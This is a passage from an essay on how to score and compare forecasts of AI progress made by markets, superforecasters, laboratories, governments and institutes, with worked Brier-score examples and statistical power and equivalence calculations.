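A forecaster improves on the market price whenever she moves away from it in the right direction by less than twice its error. If the market price is 60% and the true probability is 70%, any forecast between 60% and 80% is an improvement, so she needs to know only which way the market is wrong and roughly by how much.

In another respect, the test put the superforecasters at a disadvantage. It scored the market on its price on the day the forecasts were due, but gave the superforecasters a price from ten days earlier, which missed the news in between. Across 3,175 questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843. That difference of 0.0076 is almost half the superforecasters' lead. They could have looked up newer prices, though, so their disadvantage may have been smaller.

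Most language models that were given the market price made slightly worse forecasts than the price itself. On the Forecasting Research Institute's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

An analyst can also test forecasts by betting on them. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* compares three statistical models with a prediction market on the November 2024 US elections by calculating how profitable trading would have been for someone who believed each model's probabilities. The argument for this method is that averaging Brier scores over many days can reward a flawed model whose forecasts swing predictably, if the swings happen to favor the eventual winner. But profits can depend on a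 few large bets, and the 41 election outcomes in the study were far from independent.

Some of the records needed for a similar test on AI questions are available. Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, and 95 of the recent ones concerned science and technology. They compared language models with the overall frequency of "yes" and left out market prices and expert forecasts. Comparing the market with experts would require dated probabilities from experts on the same questions, and the market's prices on the same days.

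## Laboratories, governments and independent institutes

In the comparisons so far, forecasters mostly answered questions written by other people, whereas laboratories, government bodies and independent institutes usually choose their own questions, wording and dates. No published test appears to score all three on the same AI questions, so it is unknown how much their accuracy differs, if at all. The finding of no significant difference between experts and superforecasters doesn't extend to them.

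Such a test would need questions that all three answered at about the same time, a probability or distribution for each answer, and an independent judge. The evidence so far consists of a few public forecasts whose deadlines have passed, one survey that included an institute's staff, and some better-matched comparisons from economics and intelligence analysis.

### Two laboratory forecasts that have come due

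Whether OpenAI's forecast of an automated research intern by September 2026 came true depends on what "intern" means. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal, and defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much help the system may receive.

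OpenAI also reported that, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". Someone who thinks interns need frequent guidance could reasonably rule that OpenAI met its goal, while someone who expected an intern to work alone for days could rule that it didn't. If OpenAI had given the goal an 80% chance, its Brier score would be 0.04 under the first ruling and 0.64 under the second.

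In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and people still disagree about whether the 90 percent forecast came true.

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* applied the forecast to the whole software industry. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* chose a more charitable reading, which covers only Anthropic's own code. Fortune (2026) later reported a claim by Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. The rulings differ widely:

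| Code counted | Time since forecast | Who judged | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry's | 6 months | ITPro | Not yet 90% |
| Merged into Anthropic's shared code | 7 months | Redwood Research | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | 7 months | Redwood Research | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |
| Anthropic's, measure unstated | 7 months | Amodei | "Absolutely true", then "on many teams" |
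| Anthropic's, measure unstated | 10 months | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" |

None of these rulings is based on a published measurement. Redwood Research relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and it asked the company to publish a precise figure and explain how it was measured. Cherny made his claim in a post on X. If he was right and was counting merged code, Amodei's forecast came true a few months late.

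To score Amodei's forecast, Redwood Research had to supply a probability. It took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which it thought implied a 65% chance of success within six. On the merged-code reading, the forecast failed and its Brier score is 0.65² = 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from a 50% forecast. The post's author had expected slower progress. He estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit of logarithmic score, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened.

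The twelve-month forecast is impossible to score. "May" is compatible with a 20% chance or a 70% chance, so neither outcome would count much against it. Redwood Research points out that people often misquote Amodei as saying that AI would be writing all the code by then.

Both cases concern a laboratory's forecast about its own work. The laboratory has the best information about the outcome, and an outsider who disagrees with its ruling on whether the forecast came true can't easily check. A forecast about a public benchmark would be much easier to judge. Redwood Research encouraged Anthropic to make more forecasts for the next three to twelve months with clear resolution criteria, and worried that criticising its existing forecasts would discourage it from making more.

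### Laboratory leaders and the expert panel

The panel of 339 experts described earlier expects much slower progress than laboratory leaders do. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the panel rejects such early dates. On average, the panel assigns a 23% probability to 2030 looking most like a "rapid" scenario, the one closest to the leaders' claims, and 28% to a "slow" scenario, in which AI stays close to its 2025 abilities.

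No resolved question settles this disagreement, because most of the leaders' dates haven't arrived. The panel's own question won't settle it cleanly either, because it resolves according to which scenario the average panelist chooses in 2030, so the experts will be judging their own forecast.

The resolved questions that come closest are about benchmarks. AI reached the median expert's 2030 forecast on a set of hard programming problems soon after the survey closed, and in May it came close to the experts' end-of-2026 forecast for METR's time horizon. These results suggest that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. On most readings, Amodei overestimated it in his forecast about code. But nobody asked the panel about Anthropic's code, and Amodei didn't forecast the panel's benchmarks, so the results don't show whose errors were larger. Progress could also turn out to be faster than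 the experts expect but slower than the laboratory leaders expect.

Laboratory leaders also disagree with one another. The forum post *Situational Awareness* lists several forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Elon Musk of xAI expects it by the end of 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it about a 50% chance by 2030. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gives it about a 28% chance by 2030, and the Metaculus forecast is 50% by 2033.

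If everyone meant the same thing by AGI, one could score Hassabis against Samotsvety in 2030:

| Forecast | Brier score if AGI arrives by 2030 | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Samotsvety, 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |

This would be a fair comparison of two numbers but a very weak test of laboratories against forecasters, because it would rest on a single event. The definitions also differ, as the post acknowledges, so an AI system might satisfy one person's definition years before another's, and both forecasters could be right.

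### Trend estimates from governments

Government bodies have published fewer forecasts that anyone can score. The UK Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes numbers, but many describe trends. It estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

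A doubling time on its own only summarises past results, so this is not a forecast that failed twice. The institute could have estimated the past trend correctly and still seen progress speed up afterwards. But anyone who had relied on the first figure for a year could have been badly wrong, because task lengths grow 2.8-fold in a year with a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9-fold with one of 4.7 months.

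A trend estimate becomes a forecast when its publisher says the trend will continue until some date. Others can score that forecast properly if the publisher also gives a range of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute did both when it extended a line to November 2026 and put an interval around the date. If an outside analyst extends a government's trend instead, any error is partly the analyst's, because the analyst assumed the trend would continue unchanged.

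### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

Independent institutes have sometimes been more willing to publish forecasts that others can check. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026, the group reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on track.

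A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, which is a pace of roughly one third.

The main shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. The scenario predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and computing power was mostly on pace.

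The average pace shows whether a forecaster tends to expect too much progress or too little. But it isn't a loss, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An institute whose predictions came true at paces of 0.5 and 1.5 would have an average of 1, the same as one that was exactly right both times.

The average also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the group considers less informative about progress than AI's abilities. It therefore averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

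This choice matters because the group uses the result to update its forecasts. The scenario's takeover of AI research begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusts the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to account for this.

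One prediction received two different grades because the group had published a graph with a mistake in it. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the published graph. A strict judge would use the published path, since readers saw it at the time, while someone assessing the model itself would use the corrected one.

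The grade for AI's effect on research speed has a similar problem. By early 2026, the group thought it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario came out. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year, even though it believed significant progress had occurred in between. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this had arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the category's very low figure, 17%, came mostly from the changed starting point.

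The group ruled on its own predictions, but it published every quantitative prediction and ruling in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the result. The annual *State of AI Report* also grades its own forecasts. Of ten from 2025, State of AI Report (2026) counted two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. The editors advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

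These records suggest that organisations don't always grade themselves generously. But the records can't be compared with each other, because the forecasts concern different events and a pace of 65% can't be converted into a success rate.

### Two revenue forecasts that look comparable

Forecasts by an institute and a crowd look easiest to compare on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, which was 10% below the actual figure of about $20 billion. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted $16 billion, which was 47% below the outcome of $30.4 billion. The institute, the AI Futures Project, itself remarks that the survey's respondents underestimated revenue more dramatically.

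However, the survey asked for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* make it possible to see how much this matters:

| Annualized revenue | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.5bn | about $20bn | 3.6-fold |
| The other companies | about $0.9bn | about $10.4bn | almost 12-fold |
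| All three | $6.4bn | $30.4bn | 4.8-fold |

(The 2024 figure for the other companies includes only Anthropic.) Much of the surprise came from companies that the institute's forecast didn't cover. Someone who used the same method for both questions, predicting that revenue would triple, would have forecast $16.5 billion for OpenAI, which is 18% too low, and $19.2 billion for all three companies, which is 37% too low.

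The survey also ran earlier, from late 2024 to early 2025. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so it could draw on a few more months of news and had a shorter period to forecast. The survey's respondents had worked from an outdated starting figure.

The survey's respondents gave only a total, so the comparison can't be repaired by extracting an OpenAI forecast from their answers. Two people who both said $16 billion might have expected very different amounts from OpenAI. Comparing percentage errors doesn't help either, as the example of tripling shows. A fair test would require the respondents and the institute to forecast the same quantity, either OpenAI's revenue or the combined total, on the same day.

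### Institute staff on the survey's questions

Some of the AI Futures Project's staff took the survey, which allows a much better comparison between the project and the other respondents. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

Some of the difference between them reflects whether they answered before or after OpenAI announced o3. Vollmer and Larsen forecast after the announcement and ranked 8th and 14th among the 275 people who did so. Kokotajlo forecast before it and ranked 8th among 138. All three were in about the top 6% of people who had similar information.

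If three people were drawn at random from the 413, the chance that all of them would rank 41st or better is

(41/413) × (40/412) × (39/411) = 0.0009

These ranks suggest that the staff were better than the average respondent, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The published ranks include only staff who agreed to share their names with their forecasts, and people with good ranks may have been more willing to agree. If six staff members had taken part and only the best three had agreed to be named, the chance of three such ranks would be about 1.5%. If ten had taken part, it would be about 7%.

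The calculation also treats people as the sample, so it is little evidence of how the same staff would do in another year. The staff did especially well on the computer-security benchmark Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and on public concern about AI, which rose more slowly than most expected, so they can't have succeeded on both simply by predicting more of everything. But Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, and all three expected too much progress on those benchmarks.

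Eli Lifland, another member of the project, decided how the questions resolved and which scoring method to use, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. That removed one temptation to favor his own forecasts, but he was still judging the three named forecasters, who were his colleagues. Most of the outcomes were published numbers, which left limited room for favoritism.

These forecasts also came from individuals. The institute didn't enter its own forecast, and a combined forecast from its staff might have done better or worse than any individual's. Even so, this is the closest available match to a controlled comparison for an AI institute, and laboratories and governments could easily join it by entering the same survey under their own names.

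### Matched comparisons in economics and intelligence

Economics offers a good precedent for such a test. The US Congressional Budget Office regularly compares the errors in its economic forecasts with those of the administration and a survey of private forecasters. All three forecast the same published statistics over the same periods, and the office has generally found their forecasts about equally accurate. The method would work for AI if the organisations agreed on the quantities to forecast. Accuracy may not be as similar for AI, because economic forecasters share decades of official data, while an AI laboratory may know about a model months before anyone else.

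Intelligence forecasting is closer to AI forecasting in some ways, since it concerns unusual events and some forecasters have secret information. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that the US intelligence community doesn't systematically assess the accuracy of its estimates, so researchers have had to find other ways to assess it.

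Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared intelligence reports with a play-money market open only to people in the intelligence community. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and turned them into questions for the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of probabilities, five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each report implied for each question. The researchers compared those probabilities with the market's price on the same day.

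The reports' average absolute error was 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market (p < 0.0001). Newer information explains at most part of the gap. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the error fell only to 0.394, still significantly higher than the market's. The market's lead was also largest on questions posted soon after a report came out, when its traders had the least extra news.

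Converting words to numbers is a more serious problem, because the error assigned to a report depends heavily on who reads it. For 83 of the questions, at least two readers estimated the probability that the report implied. On 22 of those, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more, as they would if one reader inferred a 20% chance and another 70%.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data. Before reading each report, the five readers had also given their own forecasts. He compared these with the market, using Brier scores:

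| Forecast | Average Brier score | p-value against the market |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 | – |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.194 | 0.74 |
| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 | 0.001 |
| Readers' own, after reading | 0.150 | 0.087 |

The readers did about as well as the market when they forecast for themselves, and worse when they tried to work out what a report implied. Readers who forecast badly themselves also tended to produce bad scores for the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores across the five readers. Mandel concluded that the study had effectively compared the market with five analysts and didn't show whether the market was better than the reports.

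His finding that the readers matched the market has limits too. The t statistic implies a 95% interval for the gap in Brier scores from roughly −0.03 to 0.04, so either the readers or the market could be modestly more accurate. The test also treats 258 reader-question pairs as independent, although they cover only 99 questions from 41 reports. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval.

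Another result suggests that the reports were useful even if their forecasts were poor. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast away from the one they thought the report implied, and in 32 of those cases they became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner think that the readers learned from a report's analysis of causes while rejecting its conclusion. A government report on AI could be valuable in the same way, and a test of forecast accuracy would not measure that value.

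The result for markets and reports doesn't transfer directly to AI, but reports on AI raise the same problem of interpretation. Anyone scoring a government report that calls an AI development "plausible" or "likely" would need several readers to turn those words into probabilities. The scorer should check how closely the readers agree before treating their average as the government's forecast, and should keep the readers' own opinions out of the probabilities, perhaps by choosing readers who haven't forecast the same questions.

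### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

The best-known comparison between a government and outsiders is the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. David Ignatius reported it in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column and attributed it to a participant in the government's forecasting project.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, have tried to trace the claim. A government study led by Seth Goldstein found that the team's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence community's prediction market over 139 questions. But those questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but Urtubey De Césaris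 and Koehler say they don't know.

The study also didn't test superforecasters separately. The winning method combined their forecasts with those of ordinary participants, using the kind of weighting and recalibration described earlier. Later papers have nevertheless described the result as a victory for superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues repeat the claim that superforecasters' team polls beat intelligence analysts. That claim may rest on this study, in which case it needs the same correction.

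Nor did the study compare typical individuals. Its 34.7% is the gap between one carefully combined forecast and one market price. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the study's other results and found that the outsiders' advantage depended on how the researchers combined their forecasts:

| Outsiders' forecasts | Compared with the intelligence community's market |
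|---|---|
| Best statistical combination | 34.7% more accurate |
| Price on their own prediction market | About equally accurate |
| Plain average | Notably less accurate |

The outsiders win, tie or lose depending on the row. The middle row is probably the fairest test of whether outsiders know more than analysts, since both groups traded on markets. The first row is more relevant to a government deciding which forecasting system to buy.

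The researchers picked the best combination after comparing many methods, but this probably exaggerates its lead only slightly, because several of the team's other methods came within 2% of it. The following year, Good Judgment compared a superforecaster-only market with the same statistical combination and found no significant difference. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that this is as close as the available data comes to comparing a superforecasters' market with the analysts' market. It is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the two markets were each compared with the combination in different years and on different questions.

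It is also unclear whether the analysts' market represented expert opinion. One reader noted in a comment on the review that analysts could trade on any question, so a specialist in Horn of Africa politics might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a break from their real work.

technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists at all. Only one, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasting, set a crowd of experts against a crowd of forecasters, and it gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers also thought that expertise might matter more in machine learning than in geopolitics, because predicting what a new model will be able to do requires some understanding of how it works. They put only 40% confidence in their suggestion that AI forecasting should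 rely more on machine-learning specialists who are keen to forecast.

A test of AI laboratories against a forecasting platform would face the problem that the Goldstein study illustrates, because a laboratory usually publishes one number, often from its chief executive, while a platform such as Metaculus publishes the median of many people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, taking a median improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group did. Metaculus might therefore beat OpenAI because it combines many forecasts, and a median of forecasts from OpenAI's own researchers might do just as well.

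## Why no significant difference is common, and what it shows

Researchers found no significant difference between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, between people with short and long timelines in the AI Digest survey, or between polls and markets in geopolitical forecasting. It is tempting to conclude that the sources in each pair are equally accurate. That conclusion needs three premises:

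1. The test found no significant difference.
2. The test would probably have found any difference large enough to matter.
3. The questions represent the ones people care about.

A large p-value shows only that the test found no significant difference. Readers can estimate the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, from the number of questions and the spread of the loss differences. To judge whether the questions are representative, they need to know who chose them and why.

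### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the loss differences between two sources have a standard deviation of σ. Their average over n questions then has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the average as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed average will usually land near δ, but one time in five it will fall more than 0.84 standard errors short. For an 80% chance of a significant result, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

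δ = 2.80 × σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

The test needs about 442 questions to detect a true gap of 0.02 in Brier score when the standard deviation is 0.15. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many questions.

| Questions | Smallest gap found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.07 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.03 | 47% |
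| 442 | 0.02 | 80% |
| 1,766 | 0.01 | over 99% |

If these inputs applied to the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, a test across questions would fail to detect a true gap of 0.02 about seven times out of eight.

These inputs are only illustrative, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. In the comparison of Metaculus with Manifold on 64 copied questions, the reported p-value implies a standard deviation of about 0.045. For superforecasters against market prices on ForecastBench, the interval that Dominus calculated implies about 0.065. Finding a gap of 0.02 takes about 40 questions at the first value and about 83 at the second.

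Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also assume a standard deviation of 0.15 but arrive at 348 questions because they use a one-sided test, which lowers the multiplier from 7.85 to 6.18. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they are looking only for programs that beat the market. Someone comparing a laboratory with a forecasting platform usually has no grounds for ruling out in advance that either is more accurate, so the two-sided figure is the relevant one.

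Their paper also shows where the standard deviation comes from. If an event has a true probability of q and two forecasters say b and p, the variance of the difference between their Brier scores is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

For a 50–50 event, the standard deviation is the distance between the two forecasts, so 0.15 means forecasts 15 percentage points apart. Metaculus and Manifold gave similar probabilities on most questions, and the superforecasters had seen a market price, which probably explains why both comparisons were less noisy.

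Forecasters who give similar probabilities are harder to tell apart, even though the difference between their scores is less noisy, because the gap in accuracy shrinks faster than the noise. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 50%, and the other is off by g. The true gap in Brier score is g² and the standard deviation of the difference on each question is g, so the test needs 7.85/g² questions. That is 87 questions if the forecasters are 30 points apart, 349 at 15 points, 785 at 10 points and 3,140 at 5 points.

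Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a simulation that illustrates how easily a test can miss a small advantage. They based the forecasts of three simulated programs on the true probabilities instead of market prices. Over about 350 questions, all three beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was significant.

### Four AI questions

In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but four questions are too few for a sign test to reach significance at the 5% level. If both groups were equally likely to win each question, the chance that one of them would win all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. A group that wins every question needs at least six questions to pass the 5% threshold, with p = 0.031.

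Six questions would still be a weak test. If experts had an 80% chance of doing better on any one AI question, they would win all six only 26% of the time. With 20 questions, they would need to win 15 for a significant result, and they would do so about 80% of the time.

The same four questions give a much smaller p-value if the analyst uses the sizes of the gaps. Under the scoring used earlier for the Olympiad forecasts, the superforecasters' logarithmic loss exceeds the experts' by 0.83, 1.25, 0.77 and 1.32. These differences are all large and similar, so a paired t-test gives p = 0.005.

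That result assumes that the four differences are independent draws from a normal distribution, and four numbers are far too few to check this. All four outcomes depend on language models, so a single surprise about those models would also produce four similar gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, reports that some experts regard forecasters' underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure. On that view, the four questions provide closer to one piece of evidence than four.

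In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus ran eight pairs of programs in which one used a higher reasoning setting than the other. The program with the higher setting won in all eight pairs, for a one-sided p-value of 0.004, but Metaculus cautioned that the comparisons were not fully independent because they used the same forecasting questions.

### Why scores come out close

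Sources that rely on the same news often give similar probabilities, and similar probabilities can't produce very different scores. If a laboratory gives 60% and a platform gives 63%, the platform's Brier score will be 0.023 better if the event happens and 0.037 worse if it doesn't. Detecting a difference in skill may take many such questions.

A program that copies the market price has a loss difference of exactly zero from the market on every question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. Dominus examined 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, nearly all from AI systems, and found that 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions.

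As Dominus points out, a system could arrive close to the market's number by its own reasoning, so close agreement doesn't prove copying. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI programs competing with them so that the programs couldn't copy them. But a laboratory or an expert forecasting AI progress can usually see the current Metaculus forecast before publishing.

Averaging members' forecasts also makes groups look more alike. Suppose the forecasts in two groups centre on the same probability for every question, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in group A and 10 in group B. On average, a member of group A then has a Brier score that is 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 worse. If each group publishes the mean of ten members' forecasts, and their deviations from the centre are independent, the gap falls to 0.003. Members of group B are still much better forecasters,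 but this would be hard to detect by comparing the two published means.

In the Metaculus tournament, nine of the ten professional forecasters, whom the site calls Pros, each outscored every AI program. When Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and the ten best programs into another, the gap between the teams was not significant. But combining forecasters helps only if they are reasonably good. In the next tournament, a team of all 274 programs did far worse against the Pros than a team of the best ten.

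Near-certain questions also make forecasters' scores more similar. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so almost anyone who saw the price could score well on them. According to Good Judgment, its superforecasters put the chance of a US interest-rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs.

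On questions about unlikely events, the outcomes that would show a difference between the forecasters may never occur. If 20 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 67% chance that none of them happens.

Questions on which both sources score the same give no evidence about which is better. If half of the questions are like this, a test needs about twice as many questions in total to detect the same difference in skill on the rest. If a program being compared with the market copies the market's forecast on two thirds of the questions, the test needs about three times as many.

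### When accuracy really is similar

Some insignificant results probably occur because the sources are about equally accurate, not because the test had low power. Failing to find a difference is better evidence of equal accuracy if the same questions revealed differences between other groups. The questions in the 2022 tournament could clearly reveal differences in accuracy, since the public trailed the median participant by about ten times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants. If the gap between experts and superforecasters had been anywhere near as large as the gap between the public and participants, it would almost certainly have been visible.

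It may not matter to a planner why two forecasts are equally accurate. If a laboratory and a platform keep publishing nearly the same probabilities because both follow the same public evidence, the planner loses little by choosing either one. The same is true if one is copying the other, as long as the copying continues.

The comparisons between Metaculus's Pros and the AI programs show most clearly that a gap is closing. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists six seasons. The score for a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the programs' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability, so a negative score means the programs did worse. The table's last column is 2.80 times the standard error calculated from each interval.

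| Season | Programs' score | 95% interval | Smallest gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 9 |

Three of these results are not significant, but they mean different things. In autumn 2024, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more, and the significant results in the seasons on either side suggest that it missed a real one. In spring 2026, it could detect gaps as small as about 5 points. The Pros gave the actual outcomes about 1.3% more probability than the programs did (in relative terms, as a geometric average), down from 22% a year earlier. The interval for spring 2026 excludes an advantage much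 above 5%.

The test became more sensitive because the scores varied less from question to question, as they would if the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together. The number of questions barely changed, from 93 to 99.

The summer 2026 result shows why the p-value is a poor guide to equality. The observed gap was smaller than in the spring, and the p-value was 0.935, compared with 0.49 for a two-sided test in the spring. But together they imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, up from 1.8, so the summer data are compatible with larger differences in either direction. Pooling the two seasons gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The teams changed between seasons, so the pooled score describes the best programs as a group rather than any one team.

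Whether a difference is significant also depends on the test. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. If there were no ties, a sign test on that split gives p ≈ 0.01, a significant win for the Pros. But the average scores were close, because many of the programs' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus wrote that its result "should not be confused with a tie".

### Testing for equivalence

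An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that two sources, A and B, are about equally accurate. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference in loss that is too small to matter. She then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The first test's null hypothesis is that A's loss exceeds B's by at least the margin, and the second's is the same with A and B swapped. If she rejects both, the true difference is probably within the margin.

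A shortcut is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level, so the interval excludes 5% at each end.

For the ten invented questions used earlier, the mean difference is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.036. The 90% interval is 0.03 ± 1.83 × 0.036, or from −0.04 to 0.10. With a margin of 0.02, the tests work out as follows:

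- Against the hypothesis that B is worse by 0.02 or more, t = (0.03 + 0.02)/0.036 = 1.39 and p = 0.10.
- Against the hypothesis that A is worse by 0.02 or more, t = (0.03 − 0.02)/0.036 = 0.28 and p = 0.61. The observed gap is itself larger than the margin, so the data can't reject this.

The ten questions therefore show neither a difference nor equivalence, so nobody can yet tell which forecaster is better or whether they are about the same. Conversely, with enough questions, a gap of 0.004 could be statistically significant and still lie well within the margin.

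The 90% interval can also show how large a margin each earlier comparison would need. The units differ from row to row.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Smallest margin it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten invented questions, Brier score | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best and worst groups in the 2022 tournament, standard deviations | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Markets and team polls, Brier score from 0 to 2 | 0.015 | −0.001 to 0.031 | 0.031 |
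| AI programs and Pros, spring 2026, points | 1.25 | −1.8 to 4.3 | 4.3 |

The tournament interval comes from the rough test across people described earlier. A margin chosen after seeing the interval would not serve its purpose, so these figures describe only how precise each study was.

Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as showing a difference. If two sources are equally accurate and the standard deviation is 0.15, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 0.02 requires about 482 questions. If the true gap is 0.01, it requires about 1,390, because the gap is then only 0.01 below the limit. With 38 questions, the 90% interval would extend about 0.04 on each side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero couldn't establish equivalence within 0.02.

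The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the forecasts. In ForecastBench's 2024 results, superforecasters beat the general public by 0.025, so with a margin of 0.02, a gap almost that large would count as no difference. A margin of 0.01 would be easier to defend, but it would require about 1,930 questions, far more than any single comparison of human forecasters on AI questions has used.

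### Equal scores, different information

Two equally accurate forecasters may be right about different things. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster A gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and forecaster B gave them 50% and 90%. Each has an average Brier score of 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70% for both events, which scores a better 0.09.

Economists study this with tests of forecast encompassing. Forecaster A encompasses forecaster B if adding B's forecasts to A's doesn't improve them. To test this, an analyst looks for the mixture of the two with the lowest loss:

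mixture = (1 − w) × A's forecast + w × B's forecast

Write L_A and L_B for the average Brier scores and G for the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The best weight on B is

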